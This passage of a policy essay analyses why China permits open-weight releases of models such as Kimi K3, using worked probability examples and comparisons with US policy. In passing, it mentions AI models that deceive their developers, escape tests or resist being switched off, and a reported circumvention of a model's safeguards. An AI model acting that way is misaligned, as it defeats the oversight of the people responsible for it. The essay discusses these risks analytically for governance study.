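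The measured-risk reading, by contrast, predicts that Beijing would stop a sufficiently dangerous model even if releasing it would still benefit China. So far, these predictions can be checked against more company decisions than government ones, and Alibaba's are the most interesting. Jordamøn (2026) traces Alibaba's turn away from openness to Qwen3-Max, which the company kept closed in September 2025. In January 2026, Chinese media described an internal dispute between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who cared more about revenue from hosted access. Around the start of April, Alibaba launched three closed models within three days. It published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, under terms seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that host the model, and then kept Qwen4-Max closed in November.

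Commercial pressure explains this sequence better than danger does, because Alibaba withheld Qwen3-Max but later published Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model. The Taipei Times (2026) attributes the spring closures to a fierce domestic price war, which Alibaba could partly escape by charging for its best models. It also notes that Z.ai and MiniMax, another startup, had come under pressure from shareholders since going public. ByteDance has always kept its main models closed. Yang of Moonshot said in March 2024, before the company opened its own models, that giving away a leading model would probably be irrational and that companies that were behind were more likely to do so.

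All this supports the strategic reading more as an account of companies than of Beijing, because Alibaba's managers were deciding what was good for Alibaba. If the government valued open flagship models as a foreign policy tool, it is a little odd that it let the country's most downloaded developer withdraw its best model several times. Perhaps Moonshot and DeepSeek supply enough prestige, or the small Qwen models, which stayed open, provide enough influence. A simpler explanation is that Beijing mostly leaves the choice to the companies and is content with either outcome.

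### Whether the state chose openness at all

One objection to the whole strategic reading is that companies chose openness for their own reasons and the state praised it afterwards. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded without much state help, and rivals then copied its approach. According to Hugging Face, Baidu went from no releases on its site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold. With hundreds of companies competing and prices falling towards zero, giving a model away may have been the only way to get anyone to try it. Lim and Wen write that the openness of Chinese models suits Xi's diplomatic message, though "not necessarily by geopolitical design". If so, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted.

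Defenders of the strategic reading can accept this history and still argue that the government chose to endorse openness. Kotasthane and colleagues think that global enthusiasm for DeepSeek changed the government's calculation and delayed any move to restrict the weights. Officials then promoted open-source work. Meinhardt and colleagues mention a policy document that encouraged academic institutions to count open-source contributions when evaluating researchers, and local governments that offered money to projects working with open-source communities. By July 2026, Xi had committed China to open-source models and to AI as an "international public good". Beijing had promised this to 29 countries, so stopping the releases would be embarrassing.

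The reply succeeds, but it doesn't establish enough for the strategic reading to tell us about China's concern over risk. Beijing endorsed a general policy after its benefits had become obvious. Officials could see that DeepSeek had made China look good without assessing whether a particular model would be useful to a bioterrorist. This order of events makes it somewhat more plausible that officials overlooked the risks in 2025, when DeepSeek's success probably surprised them as much as everyone else and gave them an easy reason to let open releases continue. Inattention is harder to excuse in July 2026, because people around the world were already discussing what K3 could do when Moonshot published its weights ten days after Xi's speech.

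## The view that open release fits a measured concern about risk

Officials who did ask what Kimi K3 could do may have decided that it wasn't dangerous enough to stop. On the measured-risk reading, Beijing has treated every open release so far in roughly this way, while fearing what some later model might do. This is consistent, because a government can fear more dangerous models and still allow the release of those it considers safe enough.

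Allowing open release is sensible only if officials can tell when models are becoming dangerous. Nobody can recall published weights, so officials have to judge each model correctly beforehand. Besides a fear of catastrophe in Beijing, the measured-risk reading therefore assumes that officials have at least a rough idea of what each model can do, and that someone would act on evidence of danger before the company published the weights.

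### Marginal risk and the danger point

Whether a model falls below the danger point depends on what people could already do without it. Suppose an amateur with textbooks, a search engine and the existing open models has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous pathogen, and a new model would raise that chance to 1.1 in 1,000. Even if the model writes impressively about virology, its marginal risk is only 1 in 10,000 for each person who tries. If it raised the chance to 50 in 1,000, its marginal risk would be 490 times as high, and any government that cared about pandemics would have a strong reason to withhold it.

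These numbers are only illustrative, but if the real ones were similar, an official could read an alarming answer from a chatbot and still reasonably approve the release. The same reasoning can mislead an official, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. An official who compared each model only with the one before it could approve ten models that each add 1 in 10,000 and together double the amateur's chance.

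A Chinese model can carry a high marginal risk even when it is well behind the best American models, as long as the companies that make those models guard them well. Anthropic, for example, decides who may use its strongest hacking model. A criminal whom Anthropic would turn away gains a new capability when the first open model of equal strength comes out, even if that happens six months later.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

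Chinese officials have published no estimates of this kind, so the evidence for the measured-risk reading comes mostly from speeches and policy papers. The most important is Xi's July 2026 address to the World AI Conference, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). In the first of four observations about how countries should develop AI, Xi called on them to encourage open source, which he presented as a "rare, historic opportunity". In the second, he asked them to "strengthen risk-awareness" and set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

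Xi did not connect the two observations. He never said that open models are riskier than closed ones, or that some might be too dangerous to publish. He also ended the second with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a criticism of American restrictions that China would find awkward to repeat if it adopted similar ones.

In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reads Xi's line on open source as a restatement of existing policy, since China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar one. Sheehan had expected more or stronger endorsements if Beijing was fully committed to open models, because they are its biggest selling point abroad and Xi aimed much of the speech at developing countries. In DigiChina's specialist forum, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*,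 Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China found the line notable because of recent speculation that Chinese companies would have to stop releasing open models. Schaefer thinks Xi indicated that China isn't ready to give up open source "just yet".

Xi opened his conclusion with an old saying, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes." Sheehan thinks this suggests that the speech set out Beijing's current plan and that Beijing would change it if the technology changed enough, though Sheehan admits that this may be over-reading. The next sentences offer firmer support. In the more literal translation Sheehan provides, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. This is the closest Xi came to the measured-risk reading, because it ties the right amount of caution to how far the technology has advanced.

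The speech was also part of a change in tone. On July 8 Xi had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes as a move from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it is going wrong. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks or get a dutiful mention alongside other topics. Lu thinks this was because Chinese models lagged, so decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. If Lu is right, concern rose as the models improved, as the measured-risk reading predicts. But Lu also thinks Chinese leaders now have more reason to show foreign audiences that they are worried too, which would produce the same speeches.

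Xi's specific requests predate the tone. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he asked for new AI laws and for systems to monitor the technology's risks, according to the state media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and he was still asking for them fifteen months later.

### "Safe", "secure" and "controllable"

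English-speaking readers can easily read more into these speeches than Xi put there. Official translators render 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security, sometimes as one and sometimes as the other, without much consistency. The translation matters in one passage, where Xi says in the English text that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Sheehan notes that the Chinese is a stock formula, 发展与安全并重, which means giving equal weight to development and *anquan*. The English version therefore sounds like a pledge of caution rather than a promise to pursue two goals at once.

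The meaning of "controllable" has changed over time. In the 2010s, by Sheehan's account, officials used it for a vague idea of state control over the whole chain of AI technology. Foreigners couldn't cut off or tamper with a controllable system. In the early 2020s, official documents began to refer explicitly to people losing control of AI. More recently, officials have also used the term for factory systems, where losing control means that a machine malfunctions. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies adds political control as another meaning.

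Open weights strengthen control in the oldest of these senses, independence from foreign suppliers, but weaken people's control over the model itself. An official who praises openness and controllability together may have only the first kind of control in mind.

Some of Xi's phrases are harder to dismiss. Sheehan traces "always under human control" to a 2021 ethics document from a science ministry committee, and says it is the standard wording for human control over AI as a whole. Arcesati believes the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI, and that Xi probably meant systems running amok. But Arcesati isn't convinced that China's leaders worry about alignment (whether a model's goals match what its developers intend) the way AI safety researchers abroad do. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control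 more as preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI.

The speech is therefore decent evidence that Xi wants people to stay in charge of AI, and weaker evidence that he fears a model that resists being switched off. It provides less evidence that he fears catastrophic misuse. "Abuses and malicious use" could include an engineered pandemic, but it could equally mean fraud and fake videos, and Xi mentioned neither weapons nor hacking.

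### The policy papers of 2025

Three documents from the summer and autumn of 2025 go into more detail. The first was the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at that year's World AI Conference. Its fifth point favors "cross-border open-source communities", technical safety guidelines for them, and the free flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The plan doesn't define "non-sensitive", but the word leaves room for withholding some resources. The tenth point recommends risk assessment, testing and "categorized and tiered management", which would allow stricter treatment of more dangerous systems. To prevent misuse, it proposes ways to trace AI services, which could work for hosted access but would do little about a model that someone runs on their own machines. The plan doesn't explicitly mention weapons or people losing control of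 AI.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions in August 2025. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, describes them in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) as a plan for spreading AI throughout society. The opinions support open-source communities and list opaque models, false answers and biased algorithms as examples of risk. These are the worries of a government that wants hospitals and factories to trust AI. CAICT argues that industry can grow sustainably only if safety is built into development from the start. On this view, safety serves growth, so policymakers could easily overlook a danger to people abroad that didn't slow growth in China.

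The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is much better evidence for the measured-risk reading. A standards committee and a computer emergency centre, both under the internet regulator, published it with help from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework mentions two risks. A flaw in an open model can spread to all the models built from it, and open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

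The framework's remedies are less impressive. For open models, it recommends only better assessment of how security flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. This addresses the first risk but not criminal misuse. To keep extremists from learning about weapons, the framework recommends that developers leave sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. That would protect an open model too, because users can't easily extract knowledge the model never acquired, although someone with the right data could train it in later. To prevent loss of control, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, but Moonshot has no way to stop copies of Kimi K3 running in other countries.

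The framework also has a scale of five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A government that wanted to permit open release up to a certain level of risk would need something like this scale. But no level requires a company to keep its weights private.

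How seriously to take the framework depends partly on its intended audience. Colville found an official commentary that recommended it as a way to win trust abroad. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge an international purpose and note the official English translation, but think the main audience was domestic. The regulator released the framework during China's annual Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting for the UN meetings a week later. The standards committee had also drafted a list of standards to implement the first version within four months of its release. Chinese experts were discussing extreme risks in Chinese, too. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered them one of the most important additions. In a commentary on the regulator's website, which China Daily reported, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework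 aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The committee published a third version in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

A major state-affiliated think tank has come close to stating the measured-risk position outright. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to materialise soon. The ranking is probably sincere, since a think tank that only wanted to impress foreigners would hardly give such a low priority to the risk that worries them most. But its views aren't necessarily the government's, and the ranking concerns only loss of control. Its findings on misuse were less reassuring. It tested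 coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

### Where Webster and Witzke expect a limit

Webster makes the most careful case that Beijing has a limit on the risk it will accept and hasn't reached it. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and a key regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on both. Webster infers that there should be some level of risk at which the government would step in, even though officials have not yet settled how to balance the two. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, similarly said that before Claude Mythos, Beijing had raised AI safety as an issue to consider but had not made up its mind.

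Webster suggests that hacking might move officials to act, but the level of risk that would prompt them may be higher than outsiders expect. China was already very vulnerable to American espionage and sabotage, so a stronger open model would change the form of that threat more than its size. A model also needs a capable user. When Anthropic used Mythos to find alarming flaws, it also had skilled security experts and enormous computing power. Webster asks whether any groups have the skills, the computers and the wish to attack China, and lack only a better open model. If there are few, a higher score on a hacking test may not worry Beijing much. This is a calculation of marginal risk, but it counts mainly the risk to China, and the result might be different for a target elsewhere, such as a hospital in Ohio.

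Change could come more suddenly. Webster suggests that a demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, of a model helping someone design a new pathogen could get the leaders' attention. A serious accident with an AI system could do the same. In either case, officials might require specific precautions but still allow open releases.

They may also believe they have time. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces an extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first. Beijing could watch what happened and then block the next open release or demand a fix.

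This is a good argument about loss of control, because a model that deceives its developers or escapes from a test will probably appear first at the company with the strongest models. The argument is weaker for misuse. If American companies guard their most capable models well, the first real attack might not come until an open model reaches the same level. Beijing would have had no earlier disaster to learn from. American test results could still give a warning if companies published them and Chinese officials believed them.

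Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, expects China's limit on open release to be closer to the American one. In July, a few days before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, he said that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 2026, *South China Morning Post*). Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release that April and gave access only to selected organisations.

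Witzke and Webster both think that the government's tolerance depends on what the models can do, although Witzke said "may" and Webster's points about hacking are reasons why Beijing might allow the release of a Mythos-level model. Meinhardt and colleagues, including Webster, had likewise cautioned in December 2025 that continued state support for open-weight models was not guaranteed.

### How to tell whether the view is true

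No evidence seems to count against an unstated limit, because a defender of the view can infer that any model Beijing permits was below the limit and any model it stops was above it. When American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 would attempt cyberattacks, a defender could point out that the best American models were much better at them. A defender could have made a similar argument about every model since DeepSeek R1. A view that fits every possible release explains very little about why officials allowed any particular one.

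Official statements don't settle this, because they are easy to make. In 2025 China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China found that the revision mainly served as a policy signal and created no new binding obligations for developers. Xi's call for emergency response may not mean preparing for a catastrophe. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt primarily with forbidden content, and warns safety researchers against reading too much into such terms. Even Sheehan and Singer, who take the 2025 framework seriously, judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks China has little willingness to make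 robust international commitments on AI safety and keep them.

A government could also set a sincere limit on risk and fail to notice when a model exceeds it. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials may set the limit in the wrong place, and any open model that passes will spread around the world. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments handle open-weight models, found large differences in safety practice between developers and countries and no commonly adopted standards. These problems are a reason to doubt that a measured policy would protect anyone, but not that Beijing has one, since people can worry about a danger and still measure it badly.

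People who hold the measured-risk view can partly answer the objection that Chinese statements about AI risk are just talk. Officials and researchers in China use Xi's words to win regulatory fights and grants, and Sheehan expects the line on loss of control to give a big boost to people who work on the problem. Some of that work had already started. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek R1, China launched a network of institutions that it presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A year later CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, as AI Safety in China reported. Building tests takes more effort than giving a speech, and officials would have less reason to want them if they had no interest in the results. However, a test does not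 constrain anyone until a bad score can delay a release.

Their better answer is to say in advance what they expect. If tolerance depends on danger, then as models become more capable:

- officials should demand more testing before release, as Schaefer predicted after Xi's speech, along with stricter rules on what companies may publish;
- restrictions should reach the strongest models first and leave small ones alone, as in the tiers that Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving toward;
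- the reasons should concern hacking, biology or autonomy, and a shocking incident with an American model should lead to changes in China.

These predictions differ from those of the strategic reading, under which Kotasthane and colleagues expect no restrictions until about late 2028. If Beijing held back a model in 2027 because of its biology scores, while Chinese companies were still competing for customers abroad, the decision would be hard to explain as a pursuit of market share. A government indifferent to catastrophic risk wouldn't do it unless foreign pressure forced it to.

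Z.ai became more cautious as its models became more capable, as this view predicts. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced that the next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. But two weeks is about as long as Moonshot ran Kimi K3 on its own servers before publishing the weights, and Z.ai may have decided on the delay without prompting from officials.

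Webster observes that asking why Beijing hasn't stopped open releases assumes there was reason to expect it would. American political scientists used to ask in the same way why China hadn't become democratic as it grew richer, and one of Webster's professors compared this to waiting for Godot. The criticism applies especially to the measured-risk reading, because its proponents can always say that the next model will be the dangerous one. They would have to give up the reading if the state's own testers found that a Chinese company's model gave real help in making a biological weapon, and officials who knew the result let the company publish the weights.

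## What a permitted release can reveal about a government's beliefs

Permission to publish a model reveals something about Beijing's beliefs only so far as a government worried about catastrophe would have acted differently. Even a worried government might permit the release of a model that posed little danger. Permission for a dangerous model would suggest that officials weren't very worried, unless they had failed to notice the danger. Webster criticizes expectations about what a worried government would do, but the inference that officials found Kimi K3's risk bearable relies on one, because it assumes that they would otherwise have stopped the release.

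### Signals and conduct

A signal is something a government says or does to tell others what it thinks. Economists and political scientists have long studied when to believe signals. A statement is "cheap talk" if lying is no harder or riskier for the speaker than telling the truth. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform a listener, but less so the further apart the two sides' interests are. A "costly signal" involves enough sacrifice or risk that an insincere government would be unwilling to send it. In 1997, James Fearon distinguished foreign policy signals that use up resources at the outset, such as moving troops, from public commitments that leaders would suffer for breaking.

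Xi's call in Shanghai to keep AI under human control required Beijing to give up fairly little, so it is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Beijing would give stronger evidence if it held back a model that was sure to win customers abroad and published the test results that had alarmed it.

Chinese officials may have wanted foreigners to notice the country's generosity or engineering when they let Moonshot publish K3, and to that extent the release was a signal. But they surely didn't allow it to communicate their views on bioterrorism to Americans. On that subject, the release is conduct that observers have to interpret. Robert Jervis made a similar distinction in 1970 between signals and "indices", behavior that observers trust because they think it is tied to what a government really wants or can do. Officials have less reason to fake conduct than speech. Still, many motives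 can lead to the same act, and a government can fail to stop a company without having any motive at all.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. In this example, there are 200 governments, 100 indifferent to catastrophic AI risk and 100 concerned about it. A company in each country wants to publish a model's weights. Ninety-five of the indifferent governments permit it, and the other five stop it for an unrelated reason, such as a quarrel with the company. Whether the concerned governments permit it depends on the model.

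Suppose first that the model is plainly below the danger point. Then 85 of the concerned governments permit it, and 15 stop it because they are unusually cautious. Another 95 indifferent governments permit it, for a total of 180. An observer who started at even odds and learned only that a government had permitted the release should now put the chance that the government is indifferent at 95/180, or about 53%, barely above the original 50%.

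If the model is plainly above the danger point, only 20 of the concerned governments permit its release. Of the 115 governments that permit it, 95 are then indifferent, so the probability that a permitting government is indifferent rises to about 83%.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The ratio is 95/85, or 1.12, for the harmless model and 95/20, or 4.75, for the dangerous one. The observer multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. Someone who initially gave indifference a 20% probability would raise it to 54% after the dangerous release. People who agree on everything about a release can therefore still disagree about whether Beijing is indifferent, because they started with different probabilities.

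A refusal would be more informative than permission. Of the 20 governments that would stop the harmless model, 5 are indifferent, so seeing a government stop it would lower the probability that it is indifferent from 50% to 25%.

These figures depend on what officials believed about the model, even if they were wrong. If they mistook a dangerous model for a harmless one, the right figure would be 53%. If nobody considered stopping the release, permission is even weaker evidence of the government's beliefs.

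Now suppose the observer also doesn't know whether officials thought the model could cause a catastrophe, and gives that even odds as well. Before the release, there is a 25% chance that officials both care about catastrophe and think this model could cause one. After it, the chance is about 7%. Permission is evidence mainly against this combination, and the observer can't tell from it which half is false. Webster more or less assumes that officials care, and infers that they saw little danger. The hawks assume that the danger was obvious, and infer that officials don't care. Each inference is reasonable given its assumption, but neither side can use the release to show that its assumption is right.

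### Why ten releases are not ten pieces of evidence

A long series of releases does not necessarily settle whether a government is indifferent to catastrophic risk. If ten releases were independent, an observer could multiply the odds of indifference by the likelihood ratio ten times. This would bring the probability of indifference to about 75% if the models were harmless, and the odds to nearly six million to one if they were dangerous.

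But these results are badly wrong if the government decided only once. A government with a general policy of allowing open release will allow the tenth model for the same reason that it allowed the first. After seeing the first release, an observer should expect the other nine whether or not the government is concerned, so the probabilities stay close to 53% and 83%. The fact that the models come from five different companies doesn't make the releases independent evidence, because the same government allowed them all.

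A later release adds evidence if it gives officials a reason to reconsider. Suppose the 95 indifferent and 85 concerned governments that permitted the harmless model must now decide on a much stronger one. If 34 of the concerned governments stop it and none of the indifferent ones do, the probability of indifference among those that still permit it rises from 53% to 65%. Nine more models of the same strength would barely change that probability. Kimi K3 is therefore better evidence than a dozen small Qwen models, provided that officials assessed it afresh instead of applying their existing rule.

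### What strategic gains do to the numbers

If open release brings a country influence and customers, every government has more reason to permit it. The indifferent governments in the example already permit it 95% of the time, so these benefits mostly change what the concerned governments do. The table keeps the 95% fixed and raises the other figures by amounts that are also invented.

| Model and gains | Concerned governments that permit | Likelihood ratio | Probability of indifference after permission |
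|---|---|---|---|
| Below the danger point, small gains | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Below the danger point, large gains | 92% | 1.03 | 51% |
| Above the danger point, small gains | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Above the danger point, large gains | 60% | 1.58 | 61% |

When a government gains a lot from openness, allowing the release of even a plainly dangerous model is only modest evidence that it is indifferent to catastrophe. Evidence that Beijing gets enormous strategic benefits from openness therefore weakens the claim that its openness proves it doesn't care about catastrophe.

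A hawk could object that a government that knowingly releases a dangerous model for market share isn't concerned in any meaningful sense. The objection is partly about words, since concern comes in degrees. If "concerned" applied only to governments that would give up large gains to prevent a catastrophe, the 20% would stand. But the other group would then include every government that cares less than that, including some that care quite a lot. An observer who reached 83% this way would have good reason to think that Beijing wasn't very concerned, but wouldn't have shown that it was indifferent.

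Hall reports that Ion Stoica doubts restrictions can stop capable models from spreading. An official who shares that doubt might also allow a release they fear, because blocking it would lose customers and achieve nothing. This is a better excuse for Washington than for Beijing, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, and stopping them would probably delay the spread of such capabilities by at least some months.

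### Open weights in Washington

The United States also permits open release, so it is a useful check on what people infer about China. The administration's July 2025 strategy, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It leaves release decisions to developers and says the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Much later in the document, it warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Neither passage mentions both open models and weapons, and Xi's speech a year later didn't connect the two either.

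American companies also publish weights. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. The White House exempted such models from its voluntary program for testing advanced models before release. The program follows a June 2026 executive order on AI's catastrophic risks, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models already released. Officials told developers about the exemption on August 4. The same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a hacking conference that the administration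 wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported.

Yet less than two months earlier, the same administration had been alarmed enough about hacking to restrict access to leading closed models. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

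According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos again on June 26. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide a few days later, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

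Hardly any government would issue such an order, whatever it believed about AI. A rare act can still be strong evidence if it is much more likely under one belief than another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government worried about AI hacking would issue the order 10% of the time and an indifferent one 1% of the time. The order would then raise the probability of concern from 50% to 91%. No permitted release in the example changes the probability nearly as much.

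The government's specific concern is less clear. Commerce cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, and the order left Americans free to use them. A government that wanted to keep a useful weapon from China would do much the same, even if it had never considered mass harm by terrorists. Bove also describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration. A government might have issued the order only because it disliked the company, which would make the 1% too low. The same doubts will arise if Beijing restricts its own best models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) presented the curbs that Chinese officials were discussing as a sign that both countries now treat advanced AI as a national asset, which a government can restrict without thinking it dangerous.

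### The debate over banning Chinese weights

The US government has also had to decide whether Americans may use Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials considered several de facto bans in 2025: putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, publishing a security warning, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for any breach. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of them.

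After Kimi K3 arrived, the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted restrictions. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against them, and Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that American leadership depended more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. By November it was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but Reuters reported that it still hadn't restricted any Chinese AI company.

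The US response to Kimi K3 shows that a government containing very worried people can end up permitting the thing that worries them. Some of its most senior officials took the idea of sanctions seriously, and dropped it at least partly because powerful companies objected. Their worries weren't all about catastrophe, since they also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology. An observer who knew only that Washington could have acted and didn't might apply Webster's reasoning and conclude that officials found the risk acceptable, which would miss most of what happened.

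### What observers infer about Washington

The exemption for open models drew plenty of criticism. Tech Brew quoted a critic who called it "baffling", and *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argued for ending it. But commentators have mostly attributed it to something other than indifference to catastrophe. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Tech Brew suggested that a safety review of an open model would have little effect, because anyone could remove the safeguards afterwards. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), argued that closed and open models need different kinds of checks.

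Chinese state media have been no quicker to infer that Washington is indifferent to the risk. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported the exemption neutrally and added that open models might face review later if their capabilities advanced sharply. This is close to a measured-risk reading of Washington. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) gives that reading some support, since it reported that officials had told the industry they might extend the program. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) gave a strategic reading instead, attributing a congressional bill promoting American open models to anxiety about China's rise.

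American hawks also want their government to promote open models. A November report by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and its first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. The committees evidently don't think that promoting open models shows indifference to catastrophe, at least in the case of the US government.

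Washington also permits open-weight releases, so anyone who infers from permission alone that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophic risk should either conclude the same about Washington or explain how the cases differ. It isn't absurd to think that both governments care too little, but then the releases wouldn't show that China is less concerned than the United States, which is what people usually want them to show.

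### Where the comparison fails

Several differences could justify a harsher conclusion about Beijing, and the most important is probably how capable the models are. American companies mostly choose to keep their strongest models closed, and in July 2026 Axios described powerful American open alternatives as limited at best. Washington therefore hasn't had to decide whether to allow the open release of an American counterpart to Kimi K3. Its permission looks more like the 85% case in the example, while Beijing's may be closer to the 20% case, depending on how dangerous the Chinese models are.

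The American government also has weaker powers over publication. US export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and according to a Harvard Law Review essay, this exemption is a plausible defense for Anthropic against the June order. It would seem to suit a company that publishes its weights even better. One of Anthropic's customers has already sued over the order. American officials who wanted to block an open model would have to expect a legal fight, so they would stop fewer releases even if they were concerned. Legal limits may matter less than this suggests, though, because officials who were frightened enough issued the June order without waiting for the courts. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to its own published advice since 2009.

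The two governments also differ in how readily they regulate. Cairncross said that a regulatory regime for AI would be obsolete within 48 hours. Officials who believe this will choose not to regulate many things that worry them. Beijing is not reluctant to regulate, so when it permits a release, that is somewhat stronger evidence that it isn't worried, provided that its regulators could have recognized a dangerous model.

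Finally, observers know much more about how Washington reached its decisions than about how Beijing did. American officials leaked the failed attempts at a ban, companies lobbied partly in public, and Congress published its findings. Observers can therefore judge American concern without relying much on what the government permitted. For Beijing they have the releases, the speeches and a few anonymous accounts, so they rely more on the releases. But the lack of other evidence doesn't raise the releases' likelihood ratio above 1.12. If the treasury secretary's Chinese counterpart argued for stopping Kimi K3 and lost, the weights would still have appeared on Hugging Face.

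## How dangerous the released models have been

How much Beijing's permission for Kimi K3 reveals depends on how dangerous the model was. Testers in several countries have measured how well Chinese models can hack. Much less has been published on whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon, which might kill far more people than hacking.

### Capability and safeguards

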